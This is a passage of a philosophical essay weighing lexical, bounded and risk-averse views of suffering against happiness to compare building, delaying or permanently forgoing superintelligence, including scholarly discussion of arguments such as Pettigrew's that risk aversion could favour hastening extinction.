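- No Reverse Repugnant Conclusion: some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
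- Always outweighable: whatever good lives we add to a population, adding enough bad lives along with them makes things worse overall, even if each bad life is only just not worth living.

The fourth premise is named after the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, which the philosopher Tim Mulgan finds repugnant. This is the claim that ten billion long lives of pure agony would be better than a vast enough number of lives that are almost worth living.

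The first half of the proof goes from many tortured lives to one. Call a life that is only just not worth living "lousy", and suppose that one tortured life is at least as good as 1,000 lousy ones. By separability, adding the same lives to both sides preserves this comparison. Adding a tortured life shows that two tortured lives are at least as good as one tortured life and 1,000 lousy ones. Adding 1,000 lousy lives to the original comparison instead shows that one tortured life and 1,000 lousy ones are at least as good as 2,000 lousy ones. By transitivity, two tortured lives are at least as good as 2,000 lousy ones.

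Repeating these steps yields the result that ten billion tortured lives are at least as good as ten trillion lousy ones. If the number in the fourth premise is ten billion, this result contradicts that premise. Any other number in place of 1,000 would lead to the same contradiction. By completeness, one tortured life must therefore be worse than any number of lousy lives.

For the second half, take any population X and any group of happy lives Y. By the fifth premise, there is some number n of lousy lives that would make it worse to add Y and the lousy lives together. One tortured life is worse than those n lousy lives, so putting it in their place makes things worse still. If ">" means "is better than",

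X > X + Y + n lousy lives > X + Y + one tortured life.

The population was therefore better without the happy lives and the tortured one, however good the happy lives were.

### Giving up a premise

Some people find the conclusion convincing on its own. In Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child in a cellar, and a few citizens leave rather than accept this. Readers who sympathise with them may seem to share the lexical view, but Mogensen thinks leaving makes more sense as a refusal to take part in a wrong than as a judgement that the city is bad overall, because it does nothing for the child. He then imagines that the child lives in a distant country, that the city doesn't benefit from her misery, and that rescuing her would destroy the city. In that case, he no longer feels that the city's happiness is too little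 to justify leaving her there.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* objects that the child's misery is far from the worst suffering possible, and that destroying a city could be bad for reasons other than lost happiness. Both points are fair, so the story is weak evidence either way.

Mogensen cannot take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity, and he finds separability nearly as compelling. Without separability, the value of having children today could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

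Completeness is easier to doubt, since some populations may be neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. Even without it, the other four premises imply that some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, is too many for any amount of happiness to outweigh. Mogensen points out that this number is small on a cosmic scale. He cites an estimate of 10^28 expected future people, so if each had a one in 10^18 chance of a tortured life, the expected number of tortured lives would be ten billion.

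The weaker conclusion has very different implications for forgoing superintelligence than for building it. If 10 billion people are born every century for a million years, that makes 10^14 people. They would reach the limit only if at least one in 10,000 had a life that bad.

Classical utilitarians reject the fourth premise and accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. For them, if a life of agony is worth −100 and a lousy one −1, ten billion lives of agony are better than two trillion lousy ones. Someone who finds this unacceptable could deny both the fourth premise and the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, and say that such populations sometimes cannot be ranked. Mogensen shows that even on this view, the sudden end of all sentient life would not be worse than a future with enough tortured lives, however many blissful lives that future also contained.

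The fifth premise offers a more promising way out. Mogensen describes a theory that gives each life two scores, one for what is deep and important in it and one for more trivial goods and bads. Outcomes are ranked by their total on the first score, and the second only breaks ties. If an excellent life scores (5, 0), a tortured life (−8, 0) and a lousy life (0, −1), then one excellent life and a trillion lousy ones add up to (5, −1 trillion). This ranks above an empty world at (0, 0), which violates the fifth premise. Two excellent lives and one tortured life add up to (2, 0), so deep goods can outweigh torture on this theory. Nebel's *Totalism Without Repugnance* develops a more refined theory of this type.

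Someone who holds such a theory has a finite break-even weight for deep goods but none for shallow ones. A superintelligent civilisation could not make up for a single tortured life by filling galaxies with simple digital pleasures, but it could by filling them with love and understanding. The theory's drawback is that a single excellent life would justify creating any number of lousy ones.

That drawback also affects how good we judge the present world to be, and so the value of keeping it by forgoing superintelligence. Because so many wild animals die soon after birth, Mogensen finds it disturbingly plausible that most animal lives are not worth living, though they may be only slightly bad. If enough bad lives can always outweigh good ones, the number of these animals could make the world bad on balance. Otherwise, the best human lives may be enough to keep it good.

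### Extinction and the wider costs

Mogensen thinks the most serious problem with the lexical conclusion is that it seems to favour the extinction of all sentient life, since more tortured lives are almost certain if sentient life continues. He mentions two ways to soften this problem. The threshold for a tortured life could be so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever cross it. The conclusion also ranks outcomes but doesn't determine what anyone ought to do, so there may be separate reasons to preserve humanity.

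The Center for Reducing Suffering adds that a surviving humanity might reduce severe suffering, for example by helping wild animals or changing the biology that makes suffering possible. Human extinction alone would leave wild animals as they are. This defence also applies to forgoing superintelligence, because people could still pursue these projects without it. But if the projects need abilities far beyond ours, they are a reason to build it, provided the risk stays within the tiny limits worked out above.

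Ord argues that the stricter lexical views are callous. In one case, someone in a utopia pricks a thumb while smelling a rose and finds the scent well worth the pain. If no happiness can outweigh even a pinprick, it would be right to strip everyone in that world of their joy to prevent the pinprick. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that the case starts from an existing utopia, so readers see any change as a loss. If the choice were between creating a blissful world with some pain and a calm one with none, choosing the calm one would be less obviously wrong. This reply helps defend forgoing superintelligence, since most of the happy beings at stake don't exist yet, but it doesn't help defend denying existing people what they want and superintelligence could give them.

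Ord also argues that anyone who thinks human lives are bad on average should, other things equal, welcome early deaths and regret good hospitals. The Center for Reducing Suffering answers that some versions of these views count a frustrated wish to live as a harm. It adds that a classical utilitarian would have to welcome a mother's death if enough isolated, blissful minds replaced her.

### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

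One argument for lexical views is that their rivals imply the Very Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that a world of very happy people and no suffering is worse than a world with many more people who only suffer, if the second world also has a large enough number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

Suppose the first world has a billion people at +100 each, for a total of 100 billion. The second has ten billion people at −100 and everyone else at +0.1. For a classical utilitarian, the second world is better once it has more than 11 trillion barely good lives. Counting suffering ten times as much only raises that threshold to 101 trillion, so extra weight on suffering doesn't avoid the conclusion.

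DiGiovanni objects that this violates what he calls the Perfection Dominance Principle. According to this principle, a world where nobody experiences anything bad and everyone's life is arbitrarily good is no worse than any world containing an arbitrarily large number of beings who experience nothing but arbitrarily terrible suffering. Lexical views can satisfy the principle because, on these views, barely good lives never make up for the miserable ones.

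The principle is hard to reject outright, but it supports forgoing superintelligence only indirectly. A civilisation without superintelligence isn't a perfect world, and some of its members suffer terribly, so the principle doesn't rank it against a vast future that also contains terrible suffering. DiGiovanni also acknowledges that every theory in population ethics has to give up something very plausible, and he takes this as a reason for moral uncertainty rather than for confidence in a lexical view.

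### Crisp's asteroid

In *Pessimism about the Future*, Roger Crisp considers a huge asteroid that is about to hit Earth, instantly destroying all sentient life there and preventing any from evolving again. He doesn't argue that this would be good overall, only that thinking so is at least as reasonable as thinking it would be bad or having no opinion.

Without the asteroid, the future will contain billions of hours of agony from illness, accidents and torture. Since big numbers are hard to judge, Crisp considers a single hour of severe electric-shock torture, including its terror and humiliation. He thinks the view that no amount of pleasure could counterbalance this hour is as reasonable as the view that some amount could. Many people accept similar claims about two bad things, such as that a year of agony is worse than any number of years of pain from a hangnail. Pleasure and pain differ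 even more than two pains do, so Crisp sees no reason to rule out a similar claim about them.

One objection is that the hour of torture seems less decisive when it is split up. Someone might choose death over a long, happy life that begins with an hour of torture, but accept the same life if the torture came as 3,600 separate seconds many years apart. Crisp answers that people may be failing to add up how bad the separate seconds are, or that the hour may be worse than the separate seconds combined because dread and despair take time to develop. The second answer is stronger, but it means that scattered moments of intense pain might not count as the worst kind of suffering, which would matter a great deal for digital minds that run for only a second.

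Most people who have views on torture have never experienced it, and those who have may be unable to recall how it felt. Crisp quotes the writer Harriet Martineau, who suffered excruciating pain from a tumour and could later remember that it had happened but not what it was like. These limits are a good reason to distrust a comfortable person's confidence that happiness could make up for torture, but they don't establish that nothing could.

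Crisp compares extinction with an ordinary future, which is roughly what we would have if we forwent superintelligence. His pessimist would therefore prefer extinction by asteroid to forgoing superintelligence, and could choose between forgoing and building it only by comparing amounts of agony. Crisp notes that pessimism makes many questions about probability unnecessary, since the ordinary future is sure to contain hours of torture. Those questions become necessary again when the alternative to that future is superintelligence. He also allows for the opposite view, that some experience is so good that no amount of suffering could outweigh it. He finds this less plausible but thinks that optimism based on it could be just as reasonable. Someone who held this view might build superintelligence at almost any risk.

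### Stepping down from agony to a pinprick

The best-known argument against lexical threshold views uses a series of pains, each slightly milder than the last, running from the worst agony to a pinprick. Ord asks whether a million people at one level of pain could be infinitely worse off than a million at the next level down, when they can barely feel the difference. If not, each level is only finitely many times as bad as the next, so the worst agony is only finitely many times as bad as a pinprick. Since some happiness can outweigh a pinprick, enough happiness should be able to outweigh the agony.

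Ord allows three ways to escape his argument, all of which he finds very unintuitive. A barely noticeable increase in pain could make it infinitely worse, one extra pinprick could do the same, or there could be a point at which no further happiness, however great, would improve the world even slightly.

Crisp answers that we don't need to know exactly where the change happens. We can be sure that one man is bald and another isn't without knowing which lost hair makes the difference, and in the same way we can be sure that torture is agonising and a hangnail isn't. The Center for Reducing Suffering objects that describing one pain as "finitely many times as bad" as another already assumes that value behaves like ordinary numbers, which people with lexical views deny. On the two-number scores above, for example, some ratios don't exist. But those scores don't solve Ord's problem, because they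 still leave open how bad a pain must be before it affects the first number.

*Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* poses a dilemma for these views. If the threshold depends on how intense the suffering is, it is better for a billion people to suffer just below it than for one person to suffer just above it. If it depends on the total amount of suffering, a population just short of the threshold should give up any amount of joy to spare one more person from stepping on a Lego brick. Past suffering might already have taken the world over that threshold, in which case preventing any further pain would take priority over all happiness.

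In a reply below the essay, a defender of lexical views argues that suffering could become steadily milder without ever crossing the threshold, just as subtracting 1/3, then 1/9, then 1/27 and so on from 1 never gets you down to 0.2. But a torturer who turns the voltage down one volt at a time does reach zero, so the reply works only if the experience changes drastically between two almost identical settings.

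Ord also distrusts the intuitions behind lexical views because people feel much the same about a million sufferers as about a billion, an insensitivity to numbers known as scope neglect. Crisp's example avoids a large number on one side of the comparison by using a single hour of torture, but the happiness on the other side is still too vast to imagine. The Center for Reducing Suffering responds that the intuition that many small things must add up to something big may be just as unreliable.

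I find the continuity argument against a sharp threshold fairly strong, but it has little bearing on whether to build superintelligence. If there are 100 steps from agony to a pinprick, and each pain is ten times as bad as the next one down, then one person's agony is as bad as 10^100 pinpricks. The suffering weight for agony would be finite but could still be enormous, and in the running example, forgoing superintelligence is the best choice at any weight above 80.

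Uncertainty causes more trouble for lexical views. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, warns that they may become irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. Someone who always minimises expected severe suffering would give up a 40% chance of flourishing to reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion. They could avoid this by ignoring any chance below one in 1,000. But a civilisation following this rule could take 1,000 separate risks just under that limit, which would give it about a 63% chance of catastrophe. Even someone with only a small credence in a lexical view may face similar trouble.

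### When goods have a ceiling

On Ord's third escape, further happiness eventually adds almost nothing. Bounded views work this way, since each additional good adds less value than the one before and the total approaches a ceiling. Such views are less strange than they sound. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) examines them because they fit the intuition that a guaranteed common-sense utopia is worth more than a tiny chance of something better.

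The ceiling has to apply to the difference humanity makes. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range the value curve is almost straight, so the view would have nearly the same implications as one with no ceiling.

Suppose that x units of good are worth 1 − 2^(−x). The first unit is worth half the upper limit of 1, and each further unit adds half of what remains. Bads follow the same curve in the negative direction, with a lower limit of −1. Forethought compares an option that produces 10 units of good and 1 of bad with one that produces 5 units of good and no bad. Which option is better depends on whether we apply the curve to goods and bads separately or to the total after subtracting bads from goods.

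| Option | Goods and bads separately | Goods and bads jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 good, 1 bad | 0.999 − 0.5 = 0.499 | Value of 9 good: 0.998 |
| 5 good, 0 bad | 0.969 | 0.969 |

Under separate aggregation, the first unit of bad takes away far more value than the last few units of good add, so the smaller, flawless future is better. Joint aggregation ranks the larger future higher because the unit of bad only cancels the tenth unit of good, which was worth almost nothing.

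Under separate aggregation, putting even a tiny share of resources to bad uses can greatly reduce the value of a cosmic-scale future. Forethought supposes that a common-sense utopia around a single star achieves half the maximum possible value from goods, and that humanity settles all 10^22 stars within its reach. If the resources of one of those stars go to bad uses, the bads reach half their maximum possible disvalue. The total is then at most 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so misusing one part in 10^22 of the resources is enough to lose half of the achievable value. If bads weigh more than goods, an even smaller share would be enough.

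Joint aggregation avoids this, but it can make a small change matter so much that the result is hard to believe. If a million galaxies of misery are exactly balanced by galaxies of happiness, the universe has zero total value. Adding a utopia around one star would then make the whole universe count as a mostly great future.

A floor under bads is also hard to defend, because in a world already close to the floor, separate aggregation could favour adding vast further suffering for the sake of a little happiness. If goods have a ceiling but bads have no floor, some amounts of suffering are too great for any happiness to outweigh. This view resembles a lexical threshold, but it doesn't require two nearly identical pains to differ infinitely in badness. Because every outcome still has a finite value, a small enough risk of such suffering can be acceptable.

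Forethought illustrates such a view by setting the best feasible future at 1, a common-sense utopia at 0.8, extinction at 0 and the worst feasible future at −10,000. In the running example, these values give building now a score of 0.5 − 0.05 × 10,000 = −499.5 and building later a score of 0.4 − 0.005 × 10,000 = −49.6. Extinction would be better than either, because a small chance of the worst future outweighs a much larger chance of the best.

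Forgoing superintelligence can now score above extinction's 0, since a small civilisation can be worth a good deal. If that civilisation were certain to become a common-sense utopia, forgoing would score 0.8 and would be better than building now even with no risk of astronomical suffering. If the civilisation had a 50% chance of becoming one and was otherwise worth nothing, forgoing would score 0.4. Building now would be better only if the chance of astronomical suffering were below one in 100,000.

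These scores assume that the utopia contains very little suffering. Forethought thinks the misery of farmed animals today may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. With separate aggregation and no floor, a civilisation that kept factory farming permanently could score below 0. In that case, forgoing would still be better than building now, but worse than extinction.

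## Common-sense caution and aversion to risk

The views considered so far rank outcomes by the happiness and suffering in them. In ordinary morality, it also matters who would suffer, whether they agreed to the risk and who would gain from it. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally may therefore still think it wrong to build superintelligence.

### Risking severe harm without consent

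If only urgent treatment will save an injured passenger from chronic pain, it seems right for the driver to speed to hospital, even though this puts pedestrians in slightly more danger. It would seem wrong to drive just as fast to make someone's pleasure more intense. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) uses these cases to argue that it is especially hard to justify exposing people to severe harm for a pure benefit, meaning one that doesn't reduce anything bad.

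It is also worse to endanger people who have not consented, and worse if someone else gets the benefit. It is worse still if the person deciding is the one who gains, like someone who risks a stranger's life to make a fortune. This fits the refusals in Rozin and Royzman's pilot study, where pressing the button would have given one person intense pain so that ten others could have pleasure.

Knutsson finds these features in plans to settle space and create vast numbers of happy beings. Beings who don't exist yet cannot consent to a risk of extreme suffering. Creating happy lives would add benefits rather than prevent harm, since a planet that stays lifeless is not a disaster for anyone. The victims would never have had a chance at the happiness, because a flourishing future and a terrible one would contain different individuals. In the running example, the minds that suffer in the 5% outcome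 gain nothing from the 50% chance of flourishing.

Knutsson compares creating such a future with leaving it uncreated, which is close to the choice between building and forgoing superintelligence. Some people would answer that the good future has value beyond its worth to anyone in it, such as scientific progress or the flourishing of civilisation. Knutsson thinks this makes matters worse, because someone would suffer for something that benefits no one. He likens it to accepting the misery and death of innocent people for the sake of national glory.

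The argument doesn't necessarily condemn parenthood. Every parent exposes a child to some risk of terrible suffering without asking, but the same child might enjoy life, so the risk and the benefit at least go to one person. The argument does still count against a civilisation that continues without superintelligence, because each new generation will include some people whose lives go horribly. Knutsson accepts this, but on his reasoning forgoing superintelligence imposes far less risk than building it.

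### The ordinary reasons to build

Superintelligence might also cure people who are ill now, which seems more like the drive to hospital than a pure benefit. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He imagines doctors regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's patients have lost and killing every cell of a tumour without side effects.

In his simplest model, people now alive have on average 40 years left without superintelligence. If building it goes well, they have 1,400, on the assumption that medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that building it kills everyone at once, building gives the longer life expectancy when

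(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. In the running example, even if everyone now alive died at once in every outcome except flourishing, building now would give them 0.5 × 1,400 = 700 expected years, against 40 if humanity forwent superintelligence.

Death is the worst possible outcome in this model, and Bostrom deliberately leaves out digital minds that matter morally. Suppose instead that in the terrible future, people now alive suffer for 1,400 years each. Building superintelligence now then gives each of them an expected 0.05 × 1,400 = 70 years of torment. Anyone who thinks it would take more than about nine good years to make up for one year of torment should prefer to forgo superintelligence, even if they care only about people who already exist.

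The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. Patients choose surgery for themselves, but whoever builds superintelligence imposes the risk on everybody, including people who would refuse it. One of them is the mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who is 58 and worries that AI may kill him before he reaches 65. He finds the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Future minds would also share the danger, though they never had the illness that the surgery is meant to treat. Knutsson notes that a group which averts its own deaths in this way exposes others to risk partly for its own sake.

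### What common sense recommends

Forgoing superintelligence also affects people who have not agreed to it. A permanent ban would bind even a dying patient who would gladly accept the risks of superintelligence. Common sense usually treats letting a disease run its course as less bad than causing a death, and Knutsson suggests, without relying on it, that failing to create someone may not count as imposing a risk. Still, a government that banned a cure could hardly avoid blame for the resulting deaths just because the disease was their direct cause.

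The strongest common-sense reason for building superintelligence is the cures it might find, but that reason would disappear if less powerful AI could find them too. If only superintelligence could find them, a small enough risk might be acceptable, just as it is acceptable to drive fast to hospital when doing so is only slightly more dangerous. But a 5% chance of astronomical suffering is more than a slight increase in danger.

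Public institutions are also cautious about risks of this size. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts on 24 risks from AI. Even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10% for five of the risks. Under many frameworks for governing risk, a 10% chance over five years would be intolerable, but this would normally lead to compulsory safety measures rather than a permanent ban on the technology. The catastrophes in the study are also not specifically s-risks.

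In the running example, common-sense morality counts fairly clearly against building now. It is divided between building later and forgoing, since people who think first of present patients will lean toward building later, while those who think first of unconsenting victims will lean toward forgoing. This division is a difficulty for any method that gives common-sense morality its own vote.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

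A gamble can seem too risky even if it wrongs nobody. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, considers someone choosing between law school and music school. For them, a successful legal career has a utility of 1, a successful musical career 10, and failure in either 0, where utility measures how good an outcome is. They have a 99% chance of success in law and a 10% chance in music, so the expected utility is 0.99 for law and 1 for music. Standard theory therefore recommends music school, but preferring the near-certain legal career seems sensible. Buchak thinks the standard theory leaves out how a person trades off a good worst case against a good best case.

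Her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, is easiest to see by first calculating an ordinary expected value in an unusual way. Start with an option's worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well. If we build superintelligence now in the running example, the worst outcome is −100. There is a 95% chance of doing at least 100 points better than that, and a 50% chance of doing 100 points better again:

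−100 + 0.95 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 45.

The new rule replaces each of these probabilities p with r(p), where r is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and expresses the person's attitude to risk. A cautious person's r gives improvements less weight than their probability, especially unlikely ones. With r(p) = p², the 95% becomes 90.25% and the 50% becomes 25%, so building scores −100 + 90.25 + 25 = 15.25. Forgoing has only one outcome in the example, so it scores 0 whatever r is.

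More generally, let r(p) = pⁿ. A person with n = 1 is neutral about risk, and larger values of n mean more caution. The second column of the table illustrates what each value means in everyday choices.

| n | Sure gain that is as good as a 50% chance of 100 | Build now | Build later | Forgo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 45 | 39.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 35 | 27.9 | 24.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 15.3 | 15.0 | 0 |
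| 2.6 | 16 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 12.5 | −1.8 | 4.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | −19.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

If the only options are building now and forgoing, forgoing is better once n exceeds about 2.9. If building later is also an option, building now is best up to about 2.0, building later from there to about 4.2, and forgoing above that. Someone would have to be very cautious to forgo superintelligence for this reason alone. At n = 4.2, they would rather have 6 points for certain than a 50% chance of 100.

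Moderate caution and a moderate weight on suffering can together change the verdict when neither would alone. At n = 2, the break-even weight on suffering falls from 10 to 2.6 for building now, and from 80 to 16 for building later. A person with a suffering weight of 3 and n = 2 would therefore rather forgo superintelligence than build it now.

Caution about risk favours forgoing superintelligence only if building it could lead to something worse. If the example had no chance of astronomical suffering, forgoing would be as bad as the worst outcome of building, and no value of n would favour it. But for people now alive, extinction is much worse than forgoing. In Bostrom's model, if building gives them a 50% chance of 1,400 years of life and a 50% chance of immediate death, they should refuse the gamble when n is above about 5.1.

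*Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew 2022) discusses an objection to risk-averse decision-making. A birdwatcher can visit a reserve where she will certainly see 49 new species, or one where she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, with even odds. The next day she faces a similar choice, except that the risky reserve has 100 new species if the migration has started and none if it hasn't. If she is cautious, she takes the safe reserve both times and sees 98, though taking both risks would have guaranteed her 100. Pettigrew replies that if she knows about both choices in advance, she will plan for them together and see the 100. Either way, nobody can offset a permanent decision about superintelligence with a second gamble. Buchak notes that attitudes to risk matter most in one-off choices like this, where the possible outcomes are very different.

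### Pettigrew's case for hastening extinction

Pettigrew uses this theory to challenge longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is among the most urgent things anyone can do. Many longtermists want to prevent human extinction because so many happy people could live in the future. Pettigrew compares extinction with survival on Earth and counts a year of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure as one unit of value. A happy future with 10 billion people alive at any time for a billion years is therefore worth 10^19 units.

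A donor can do nothing or give to one of two imaginary charities. The Quiet End Foundation works for a painless end to humanity, and the Happy Future Fund works for a long and happy future. Each charity changes the probabilities by tiny amounts, shown in the table as multiples of one in ten billion.

| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing | Change from Quiet End | Change from Happy Future |
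|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in a million | −2 | +3 |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^13 | About 99.9% | −2 | +2 |
| Extinction within a century | 10^6 | 1 in 1,000 | +6 | −6 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in a billion | −2 | +1 |

The Happy Future Fund makes the miserable future slightly more likely because it might lengthen the future without making it happy. Donating to it still does the most good in expectation. But Pettigrew finds that if r(p) = pⁿ with n above 3/2, the order reverses, with Quiet End first, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last. On these numbers, though, the reversal starts at about n = 1.08, which is very slight risk aversion.

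At n = 1.5, the risk function turns the one-in-a-million chance of the happy future into one in a billion, so that future's contribution drops from 10^13 to 10^10. The miserable future's contribution grows from −10^10 to −1.5 × 10^10. Quiet End removes a fifth of the chance of misery, which now adds about 3 billion units, and one five-thousandth of the chance of the happy future, which now subtracts only about 3 million.

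Pettigrew says he cannot find where the argument goes wrong but hopes that it does, and he doesn't offer its conclusion as advice. He thinks the argument casts doubt on the similar arguments longtermists use for their own projects.

### The same case without risk aversion

A donor who is neutral about risk can also reach this conclusion by giving suffering more weight than happiness. Let w be the weight of suffering relative to happiness. Switching from the Happy Future Fund to Quiet End lowers the chance of the happy future by 5 parts in ten billion and the chance of the miserable one by 3 parts. The two futures are equally large and other futures are too small to matter, so Quiet End is better if 3w > 5, or w is above about 5/3. Compared with doing nothing, Quiet End lowers both chances by 2 parts, so any weight noticeably above 1 favours it.

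The threshold is very different if the choice is between certain extinction and the status quo. The status quo contains about 2 × 10^13 units of expected happiness, half from the long happy future and half from the mediocre ones, and 10^10 units of expected suffering. Extinction is therefore better only if a unit of suffering is given more than about 2,000 times the weight of a unit of happiness.

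The thresholds differ because Quiet End takes the same amount of probability from the happy future as from the miserable one, and the happy future is a thousand times more likely to begin with. Quiet End therefore removes a fifth of the chance of the miserable future but very little of the chance of the happy one, whereas certain extinction eliminates both. Even a cautious donor with n = 1.5, who would give money to hasten extinction, should refuse to guarantee it, since the status quo scores about 9.98 × 10^12 on the risk-weighted rule and certain extinction scores 10^6.

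Permanently forgoing superintelligence is much more like pressing the button, because it rules out all the flourishing along with all the danger. The figure of 5/3 is therefore a poor guide to how much weight on suffering would justify that decision.

Pettigrew revised the model later in 2022, in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* In the revised model, a long happy future has a one in 100,000 chance and a long miserable one has a one in ten million chance. The charities also change the chance of each future without extinction in proportion to how likely it already was. The break-even weight is then about 100, both for a small donation and for the all-or-nothing choice.

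Risk aversion has a stronger effect in the revised model. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, calculates that certain extinction is better than certain survival for anyone with n above about 1.38. Pettigrew finds that his result holds under large changes in the chance of extinction. It is less robust if the happy future contains goods with no equally bad counterpart, such as art and science. At n = 1.5, these goods reverse the result if they make the happy future more than 2.5 times as valuable, but at n = 1.6 they don't reverse it even if they make that future 8 times as valuable.

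The result is also fragile at n = 1.5 if the charities spend some of their money on improving any future that does occur. This matters for superintelligence because safeguards would do much the same. Pettigrew leaves open whether to accept his conclusion or treat it as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

### Choosing on behalf of others

The argument so far gives only cautious people a reason to choose cautiously. Pettigrew argues that bold people should also do so when their choices could harm others. In Pettigrew's example, the leader of eight roped climbers must decide, without time to consult the others, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch below the summit. If she falls, everyone will be badly injured. All eight value the summit and fear injury equally, but three are cautious enough to want to turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, and concludes that cautious people's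 attitudes deserve extra weight. If so, a choice that affects everyone should be cautious, since most people seem to dislike risk.

Buchak goes further and says that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should assume it is as cautious as a reasonable person's could be. She applies this to climate policy and to people in roughly the next 200 years, whose attitudes we mostly cannot know. According to Mogensen, she thinks that giving the worse half of the possible outcomes five times as much weight as the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution. This weighting corresponds to an n of about 2.6.

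At that value in the running example, building later scores about 8, building now about 4 and forgoing 0. Even someone with the most cautious attitude that Buchak considers reasonable would therefore have reason to wait for safeguards rather than give up superintelligence for good. But building now is only slightly better than forgoing, and would be worse if the chance of astronomical suffering were 7% instead of 5%.

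Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that other people's attitudes to risk should count at all. They think the climbing case is more simply explained by a duty on the leader not to expose others to a significant risk of harm without their consent. This duty also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky operation on a consenting patient without first asking how the patient feels about risk in general. They don't claim that the duty is real, only that it explains people's intuitions better. If they are right, the climbing case supports Knutsson's argument about consent more than it supports a special rule for risk.

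Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also show that deferring to people's attitudes to risk can conflict with impartiality. Under one policy, Ann certainly gets a small benefit, while Bob has a 1% chance of a large benefit and otherwise gets nothing. Under another, Ann has a 98% chance of the small benefit, a 1% chance of the large one and a 1% chance of nothing, while Bob has a 2% chance of the small benefit. Two cautious people could both prefer the first policy. But in the example, the chances are linked so that either policy has a 1% chance of giving one person the large benefit and the other the small one, and a 99% chance of giving one person the small benefit and the other nothing. Someone who doesn't care which person gets which benefit should therefore find the policies equally good.

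Kowalczyk and Venkatesh take this as a reason to think that people's preferences about risk don't show what is in their interests. Mogensen, discussing a similar case, suggests instead that deferring to people's attitudes may be a way of respecting them as people who make their own decisions, even when it doesn't lead to a better outcome. If so, the reason for deferring concerns how to treat people and doesn't help us judge how good the future would be.

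Future people raise a further problem, because our choices affect who they will be and therefore their attitudes to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe prospective parents choosing between a quiet suburb and a hectic city. In either place, their child will be equally likely to have a very happy life or a very unhappy one, but the suburb would make the child cautious and the city would make the child fond of risk. If parents should judge each option by the risk attitude of the child it would produce, they should choose the city even if it makes the child's life slightly worse.

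Superintelligence would make this problem much larger, since its builders could presumably decide how digital minds feel about risk. They could make almost any gamble look acceptable by planning to fill the future with minds that love risk. Pettigrew's partial answer is that if the risk-lovers live only in the good future, they are the lucky ones, and the cautious people who would suffer in the bad future deserve more weight. That seems right, but it doesn't help if the people who would suffer also love risk.

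Mogensen adds that a person who might never exist has no defined level of wellbeing in futures where they don't exist. We therefore cannot calculate how good a gamble is for them. This problem applies to most of the people whom a choice about superintelligence could affect.

He also gives a reason to be wary of relying on one's own caution. Standard theory permits only n = 1, while risk-weighted theory permits n = 1 and many other values. Someone who is unsure which theory is right can satisfy both by choosing n = 1. This argument doesn't work against Buchak's claim that we must be cautious when choosing for others, but that claim is very hard to apply when future people are involved.

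### From extinction to forgoing superintelligence

Even for very cautious people, extinction may be a bad way to prevent a miserable future. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that it could be more effective to work directly against the likely causes of misery, such as permanent totalitarianism, factory farming and war. If two approaches reduce the chance of misery equally, the better one makes good or middling futures more likely rather than extinction. Trying to hasten extinction might also backfire, because people are unlikely to stop having children voluntarily, and the violent alternatives, such as a great war or a dangerous AI, might leave survivors in a worse world.

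These objections apply less to forgoing superintelligence because it doesn't require anyone to die. The first still applies, since building later with safeguards is a direct way to reduce the danger. The second applies to some extent, because a worldwide ban that lasted forever would need an authority with lasting power to enforce it, which could increase the risk of permanent totalitarianism.

Risk aversion can also lead to strange advice about waiting. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine that Earth and another planet have a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias, and will otherwise both become utopias. A utopia is worth 100 and a dystopia −100. Humanity could go extinct now, or first wait for a technology with a 50% chance of working that would let it prevent civilisation on the other planet. At n = 2, going extinct now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, so risk aversion favours going extinct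 now, even though waiting halves the expected suffering. Someone who gave suffering a heavy weight would wait. Aversion to risk and concern about suffering can therefore support opposite choices, even when both began as reasons to avoid a terrible future.

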